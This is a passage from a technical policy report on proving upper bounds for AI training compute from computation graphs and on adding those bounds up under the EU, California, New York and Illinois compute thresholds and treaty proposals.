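| MobileNetV3 (images) | 29.3 | 46.4 | +58% |
| YOLOv8n (object detection) | 565.8 | 545.1 | −4% |
| LSTM (text) | 0.75 | 0.80 | +7% |
| BERT Large (text) | 5,064.7 | 5,835.2 | +15% |

Prashanthi and colleagues give the error for MobileNet as 37 per cent because they divide by the profiled count. For a cap based on the graph, the relevant figure is 58 per cent, the amount by which the profiled count exceeded the graph's. The main cause was padding, because many of MobileNet's layers have few channels and the kernels used tiles of 64 or 128. A layer with 40 output channels, for instance, does 1.6 times the necessary arithmetic in a tile 64 wide. When the researchers changed one layer's channel count to a multiple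 of the tile size, that layer's error fell below 6 per cent.

BERT is the closest of the five to a modern language model, and its 15 per cent excess is larger than padding usually causes in big matrices. The paper does not break down this excess or explain why the chip did less arithmetic than expected for YOLO. A graph count without allowances would have failed as an upper bound for four of the five models. This does not contradict any proof, because the graph counts were estimates of useful work.

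*Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) reports a better match for large transformers. In what the paper calls a small experiment, a standard FLOP formula matched the total from Nsight Compute. The paper gives no error figure, so this is weak evidence, but a match is plausible because the widths of the models in the study are all multiples of 1,024, which tends to keep padding low.

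Their paper also shows why running time is a poor substitute for counting operations. On one supercomputer, a matrix multiplication in a 320-billion-parameter model ran at only 6 per cent of the chip's peak. Choosing a faster kernel reduced the model's computing time per batch from 30.1 seconds to 13.2. An operation count estimated from chip time at a fixed utilisation would have fallen by more than half, although the multiplications were mathematically the same.

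### Operations hidden in division and mathematical functions

A single operation in source code can require many on the chip. To divide by d, for example, an NVIDIA GPU first looks up an approximate value x for 1/d and then improves it with Newton's method:

e = 1 − d × x, then x′ = x + x × e

If d is 3 and the first guess is 0.3, the error e is 0.1 and the next value is 0.33. Another step gives 0.3333. Each step takes two fused multiply-adds, or four FLOPs, so a division that looks like one operation may take ten or more.

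In *Counting Without Running*, Bolet, Georgakoudis and colleagues (2025) built GPUFLOPBENCH, a benchmark to test whether language models could predict such counts from source code. They profiled 577 GPU kernels, mainly from scientific computing, and classed 373 as hard to count by static analysis. Of these, 231 used special mathematical functions, 138 used division, 191 had branches that depended on data, and 61 called external library functions, whose code may not be public. Many had more than one of these features.

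Some of the extra operations use a different number format. Dividing 64-bit numbers includes a 32-bit instruction. The language models of the time missed this instruction and often predicted zero 32-bit operations for kernels that performed many.

For a transformer, a generous allowance of FLOPs per element can cover these hidden operations. The earlier bound for the example transformer allowed 100 FLOPs per element, which added only about 1 per cent to the total. For the bound to be sound, the supplier of each mathematical function would have to state the maximum number of operations it performs, including those in any branches for unusual values. Such limits could apply to several chips, since Bolet and colleagues found the same floating-point operations in code compiled for three generations of NVIDIA GPU.

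### Custom kernels that the counter can't see into

Developers often write their own kernels for performance-critical work such as attention. In the graph, a custom kernel may appear as a single node with no description of what happens inside. According to OpenXLA's *custom call profiling*, XLA has no cost model for such kernels on TPUs, so its tools report zero FLOP/s and zero use of the matrix units while they run.

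The missing arithmetic can be substantial. One of OpenXLA's examples is an attention kernel that works on an array of 8 × 4,096 × 128 numbers. If it compares all pairs of the 4,096 tokens in each of the eight slices, it does about 69 billion FLOPs per run, none of which the tool would count. The example transformer does 6.4 billion FLOPs of attention per token in training, so moving its attention into a custom kernel would lower the reported total by 14 per cent. A developer could lower the total much further by moving the feed-forward matrices into a custom kernel too.

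Google's *Unlocking TPU performance* (2026) describes an update that lets developers inspect code inside custom kernels, which it says was previously "completely obscured". This helps an auditor see which instructions a kernel contains, but calculating a bound also requires knowing how often each instruction runs.

PyTorch lets developers register their own FLOP formula for a custom operation. Its documentation includes an example formula that returns zero, intended for operations that use negligible compute. PyTorch's FLOP counter cannot check whether a formula is correct. It can list the operations it skipped, but an operation with an incorrect formula would not be on that list.

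A checker could handle custom kernels in one of three ways:

- Reject any kernel without a proven cost formula.
- Analyse the kernel's own code, using the same rules for loops and branches as for the graph.
- Limit the kernel's running time and assume that it works at the chip's peak rate throughout.

The last method multiplies the kernel's time limit by the hardware's peak rate, so it needs no knowledge of the kernel. In one millisecond, an H100 can do at most about 2 trillion 8-bit FLOPs on its matrix units, plus 0.07 trillion on its ordinary cores. The bound is sound if the hardware stops the kernel when its time runs out, but it is loose, because a kernel that reached 25 per cent of the peak would do a quarter of the arithmetic counted.

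### Compiler rewrites

The compiler may change the program after someone has counted its arithmetic. It can lower the count by computing a repeated expression only once, or by multiplying a chain of matrices in an order that needs fewer operations. It can also raise the count when two kernels need the same intermediate result, by repeating a small calculation in both to avoid storing the result in memory. Repeating the activation function in one feed-forward part of the example transformer would cover 67 million elements per sequence. At 100 FLOPs per element, this would add 6.7 billion FLOPs, or 1.2 per cent of the FLOPs in the preceding matrix multiplication.

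One solution is to count operations after the compiler's last rewrite of the graph. A checker could use rules similar to those in XLA's cost analysis, which thomasjoerg describes as working on the compiler's own graph. The certificate would have to identify the final version of the graph, and the chip would have to run only that version. Even in the final graph, operations don't match GPU kernels one to one. OpenXLA notes that several operations can become one kernel, and one operation can become several, so the compiler would also need to supply a map from operations to kernels for the checker to verify.

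Alternatively, someone could prove that each of the compiler's rewrite rules never increases the total. The original total would then remain an upper bound however often the compiler applied the rules. Rules that can increase the total, such as one that repeats a calculation, would need a stated allowance and a limit on how often the compiler may use them.

### Fast matrix multiplication

The 2MNK rule applies to the ordinary method of multiplying matrices, but other methods give the same result with less arithmetic. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two matrices, each divided into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. His method needs 18 additions or subtractions of blocks, compared with four in the ordinary method. For large blocks, this reduces the total arithmetic, because multiplying two blocks takes far more arithmetic than adding them.

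For the feed-forward multiplication with 4,096 tokens, one round of Strassen's method takes 481 billion FLOPs instead of 550 billion, about 12 per cent fewer. Applying it again to each of the seven smaller multiplications reduces the total to 422 billion, 23 per cent below the ordinary count. The resulting matrix can differ slightly from the one the ordinary method produces because of rounding.

The kernels whose profiled counts matched the padding formula can't have used Strassen's method, because their counts would then have been well below 2MNK. But a developer could write a kernel that does use it. The ordinary count would usually still be a sound upper bound for that kernel, except on very small matrices. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices of scalars takes 25 operations with Strassen's method and 12 with the ordinary one. A checker that permits both methods should use the larger count for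 each shape, or require proof that the kernel switches to Strassen's method only when doing so reduces the number of operations.

Fast multiplication is a bigger problem for someone trying to prove that a run exceeded a threshold. If the ordinary count for a run is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, all of it from large matrix multiplications, two rounds of Strassen's method could reduce the arithmetic on the chip to about 9.2 × 10^24. The graph would be identical either way, so proving that the chip did more than 10^25 FLOPs would require either the kernels' code or hardware counter readings.

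## Whether bounds on single programs add up to the compute that laws count

AI laws set their thresholds on cumulative training compute, which is the total computation across every run that contributed to a model's training. A bound on one program covers only part of that total. Adding the bounds on several programs gives a sound bound on the total if every program that counts is included. But a computation graph doesn't show which programs count, because that depends on what each one was for and where its output went.

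### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU has the lowest thresholds in force. Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOPs, and Mayer Brown's summary of the July 2026 amendments mentions no change to it. The 10^23 threshold for treating a model as general-purpose comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not the Act.

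The Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

Laws in three US states define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". California's definition is in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. New York's is in the RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on the same day, but many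 of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

A developer that passes one of these thresholds takes on duties such as publishing safety information, but none of the laws forbids a run for being too large. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of New York's law that could also limit the computing resources AI companies use. A 2023 federal executive order, since rescinded, required registration for models above 10^26 FLOPs, according to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*.

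Proposals for international treaties do include caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. These four would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOPs. Three of them would also require licensing or monitoring above a lower threshold, between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOPs. The example transformer's trillion-token run, at up to 4.7 × 10^22 FLOPs, would need monitoring under the strictest of these. Two proposals also cap the rate of computation, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s. That rate depends on the hardware, so it can't be read from a graph.

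### What counts toward the EU total

The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines apply the rule to particular activities:

| Computation | EU cumulative total | What a checker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Which model each run started from |
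| Generating synthetic training data | Counts, unless the data is publicly accessible | Whether anyone published the data |
| Generating samples that the developer then discards | Counts | Whether other samples from the same effort went into training |
| Training weights that the developer later merges or builds on | Counts | The history of each set of weights |
| Evaluations and safety tests | Need not count | Whether the results only informed people |
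| Failed experiments | Need not count | Whether anything but a lesson came out of them |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Need not count | What the parent's output was for |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Need not count | What the auxiliary model was for |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Need not count | Which operations repeat earlier ones |

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another, the parent. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

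A single graph can reveal only recomputation, because the other distinctions depend on a run's purpose and history. Suppose a developer runs a model on a million prompts in March to test it. That run need not count, but its graph, tensor shapes and amount of compute would be the same if the developer were generating training data. If the developer trains the model on the saved answers in June, the March run has contributed to the model's capabilities and has to be added.

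The line between discarded samples and failed experiments is also hard to draw. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count because the selection needed them. But if a developer generates 90 samples, discards them, improves the prompt and then generates 10 good ones, the first 90 look like a failed experiment. Both developers use the same compute to generate samples, but the amount that legally counts could differ by a factor of ten.

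The Commission wants all operations counted equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. This makes counting from a graph easier, because the 2MNK formula needs no information about number formats. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can finish sooner, but its legal total stays the same. A report to the Commission could not count an 8-bit operation as half a FLOP, as DeepSeek does.

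The three state laws are much less detailed about what to include. Their definitions cover the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer. They don't mention synthetic data, parent models or recomputation. Counting full recomputation can matter near the threshold, since it can raise a run's total from 7.6 × 10^25 to 1.01 × 10^26 FLOPs. The state laws also count integer operations, so a table of operation counts written for the EU rules could leave out a matrix multiplication in 8-bit integers.

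An earlier version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The final version leaves out distilled models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### When one company modifies another's model

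The total can also depend on who did the work. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, the modifier can generally use up to 10^25 FLOPs without becoming the provider.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. A modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOPs could therefore make a company a provider if it doesn't know the original model's compute, but not if it does. A certificate for the modification gives the same bound in both cases.

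Under California and New York law, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 definition. On a plain reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer, even though the model's total includes the original run. A checker for these laws therefore needs information on which company did each part of the work.

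### A worked total

To get close to the 10^25 threshold, we use a larger version of the example transformer, with 64 layers, a width of 16,384 and 207 billion parameters. On sequences of 4,096 tokens, its matrix multiplications take 1.292 trillion FLOPs per token in the forward and backward passes. Rounding this up to 1.30 trillion covers elementwise operations and the optimiser.

Each training step processes 8 million tokens, so the bound on one step is

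S = 8 × 10^6 × 1.30 × 10^12 = 1.04 × 10^19 FLOPs

The developer plans at most 750,000 steps of pre-training and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. An older model with the same architecture generated part of the training data, processing 3 trillion tokens to do so. The developer kept 1 trillion of these tokens for training and has not published them. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes at most 0.44 trillion FLOPs per token if the program stores the keys and values.

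| Activity | Calculation | FLOPs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 750,000 × S | 7.80 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 10,000 × S | 0.10 × 10^24 |
| Data generation | 3 × 10^12 × 0.44 × 10^12 | 1.32 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 9.22 × 10^24 |

The total is below 10^25, and adding a further 5 per cent for padding on the chip would only raise it to 9.7 × 10^24. But the evidence is stronger for some parts of the calculation than for others. In the next table, "declared" means that the developer has stated a fact that someone could check against records, and "assumed" means that the calculation depends on a fact without evidence for it.

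| Part of the calculation | Status |
|---|---|
| FLOPs per training step | Proven from the graph and the cost table |
| FLOPs per generated token | Proven from the graph and the cost table |
| Number of training steps | Proven if the hardware limits launches of the graph, otherwise declared |
| Tokens processed to generate data | Declared |
| Training began from random weights | Proven if the certified program creates them, otherwise declared |
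| No other data requires counting | Assumed |
| No other run contributed to the model | Assumed |

Whether the total crosses the threshold can depend on the declared number of generated tokens. If the older model had actually processed 6 trillion tokens and the developer had kept the same 1 trillion, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, but the training graph, the training data and the finished model would be identical.

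A proof can sometimes replace a declaration about the starting weights. If the program loads its weights from a file, the total has to include whatever computation produced that file. But the starting weights add no compute from an earlier model's training if the certified program generates them from random numbers.

The total can also grow after release, because the Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. In this case, about 75,000 more training steps would take the model over the threshold.

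### How errors behave when bounds are added

Suppose k runs contributed to a model, and run i has a sound upper bound Uᵢ on its compute Cᵢ. Then

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ ≤ U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₖ

If the bound on each run is at most 5 per cent too high, the sum of the bounds is also at most 5 per cent too high, however many runs are added.

Leaving out a run is much worse, because the sum may then be below the true total. Six runs of 2 × 10^24 FLOPs, each continuing from the previous checkpoint, add up to 1.2 × 10^25. Each certificate would correctly show a run far below the threshold, and a regulator who saw only five of them would have no proof that the model had passed the threshold.

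Lower bounds on an incomplete list of runs can prove that a model passed a compute threshold, but upper bounds on the same list can't prove that it stayed below one. For example, if a regulator can prove that one run took at least 8 × 10^24 FLOPs and another at least 3 × 10^24, the model is over a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs whatever other runs exist.

### Aguirre's compute causal graph

Keep the Future Human, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a broader way to count compute. Its "compute causal graph" for an AI model's output is the set of digital computations whose results, if changed, could change that output. A model's training compute is the total for all the computations behind its network, including data preparation and the training of any other model whose output it learned from. The same count applies to those models in turn, and stops only where a person has significantly changed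 the input.

In the worked case, suppose training the older model took 6 × 10^24 FLOPs. The EU total excludes this, provided that the use of the older model counts as distillation. Aguirre's total includes it:

| | EU total | Aguirre's total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and data generation | 9.2 × 10^24 | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Training the older model | not counted | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Total | 9.2 × 10^24 | 1.52 × 10^25 |

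The same model is below 10^25 FLOPs by one definition and 52 per cent above it by the other. The gap can grow with each generation. If a developer trains four models in sequence with 9 × 10^24 FLOPs each, and each model after the first is trained on data produced by the previous one, every model's own training stays below 10^25 FLOPs. By Aguirre's definition, the fourth model's total is at least 3.6 × 10^25 FLOPs.

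Aguirre would also count reward models, since a different reward model would have produced different weights. Read literally, his wording would also cover recomputed activations. Like the Commission, he leaves out trial models that people looked at and discarded.

Aguirre's definition is harder to evade because developers can't avoid counting compute by building on a parent model. Missing records would also raise a developer's reported total instead of lowering it, because he wants people to assume that an earlier computation affected the output unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise.

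But his definition requires much more information. A developer that trains on another company's model output would need that company's compute figures. Web text raises the same problem on a larger scale, because some of it comes from AI models that nobody can identify. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data for roughly this reason. Aguirre's exception for significant human changes would remove some of that text from the count, but someone would have to judge which edits were significant.

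### Joining the records of separate runs

A registry of runs could supply the list of programs to add up. Aguirre proposes that companies operating in the US register every run above an estimated 10^25 FLOPs, and that whoever holds the hardware report the total computation done on it. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some form of compute usage reporting. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), New York is setting up a register of large frontier developers rather than runs, and those developers must register by 1 January 2027.

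A registry that covers only runs above a minimum size can miss a model whose total compute exceeds the legal limit. If the limit on a model's total is 10^27 FLOPs and only runs above 10^25 need registering, a developer could exceed the limit with 101 unregistered runs of 9.95 × 10^24. To prevent this, registration would have to depend on a model's total so far instead of the size of its next run.

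Signed records could show which model fed which. The record of each run would contain:

- the bound on the run's compute, with its certificate;
- a cryptographic fingerprint of every checkpoint and dataset that the run read;
- how the run used each of them, for example as starting weights or as training data;
- a fingerprint of every checkpoint and dataset that it wrote.

A checker would start from the released model and follow the fingerprints back to every earlier run. Petrie and Aarne's FLOP log does something similar between chips in a cluster, while these records would connect runs that might be years apart and in different data centres. The same records could also be used for several laws, because a checker applying the EU rules would leave out the training of a distillation parent, while one using Aguirre's definition would include it.

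The checker has to count each run only once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOPs, fine-tunes two copies with 5 × 10^23 each, and merges the results. Each copy has a total of 8.5 × 10^24, and adding the two gives 1.7 × 10^25. But the developer trained the base only once, so the correct total is 9 × 10^24. A checker that added the copies' certificates without looking at their history would wrongly put the merged model over the EU threshold.

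Fingerprints can also expose some false labels. If the answers from the March test turn up as training data in June, their fingerprint links the two runs, and the checker can add the test to the total. But changing a single character in the file changes its fingerprint, so the records would have to include every program that edits or filters data, and the checker would have to treat any file without a record as having come from outside.

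### Accounting for a whole data centre

A regulator could start from the most compute that the chips in a data centre could have performed. At an H100's overall maximum of about 2.05 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a company whose only computing power is 100 H100s can do at most 6.5 × 10^24 FLOPs in a year, so it can't pass 10^25 that year unless it uses weights or data from elsewhere. Nobody needs to find every run, see the company's graphs or know what its programs were for.

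For a large developer, capacity alone proves little, because the same calculation gives 5.3 × 10^25 FLOPs in a month for 10,000 H100s. To put an upper bound on undeclared work, the regulator has to subtract the declared work from this capacity, which requires a lower bound on the declared work. Cost certificates give only upper bounds. A certificate for at most 10^25 FLOPs would still be true if the run stopped after a day and the chips did something else for the rest of the month.

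Chip time may be easier to use. If declared jobs had all 10,000 chips to themselves for 25 days out of 30, any other work had to fit into the remaining five days, which allow at most 8.9 × 10^24 FLOPs. But if other programs shared the chips during those 25 days, and the declared jobs used only 40 per cent of the capacity, the other programs could in principle have performed another 2.7 × 10^25 FLOPs. To rule this out, the hardware would have to reserve each chip for one program at a time or count all the arithmetic.

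Capacity accounting also works only for data centres that the regulator knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden facilities is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds drop. They report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and estimate that on the order of a million are still unaccounted for.

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, although this figure rests on a single analysis of facilities that nobody was trying to hide. A data centre with 1,000 H100s is hard to find because its cooling equipment resembles that on hospitals and supermarkets. Running at 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak, it would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOPs in about ten months, but would need eight years to reach the US states' threshold of 10^26, which is too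 long to be practical.

### Whether the records can be trusted

Those who think such records are enough can point out that current laws impose duties on companies and don't require proof against a determined adversary. The Commission accepts a provider's best judgement within a 30 per cent margin. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors each year from 2028, and those auditors could also inspect compute records. A false record would have to match the hardware owner's report, the fingerprints of earlier checkpoints and what staff remember, and California protects employees who report violations of its law. Auditors could also rerun parts of a declared training run to check that it produced the model. Three of the eight treaty proposals include this method.

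The opposing argument is that all this still requires trust, but in the records rather than the arithmetic. A signature proves who made a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the stated purpose is true or that no records are missing. A developer could generate training data on an unregistered cluster, reformat it and declare it as text bought from a supplier. The total would then be wrong even though every certificate was valid. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if hidden facilities aren't found, a regulator monitors only the compute that people choose to show.

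The second argument is right about what a certificate can prove, but its importance depends on how close the declared total is to the threshold. In the worked case, the margin is 7.8 × 10^23 FLOPs, and 10,000 H100s could perform that many in just over two days at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak. An auditor would have to account for nearly every day of the cluster's time to rule out an omission that large. If the declared total were 10^24, the omitted work would have to fill the same cluster for 26 days, which would be much harder to hide from the people who run it.
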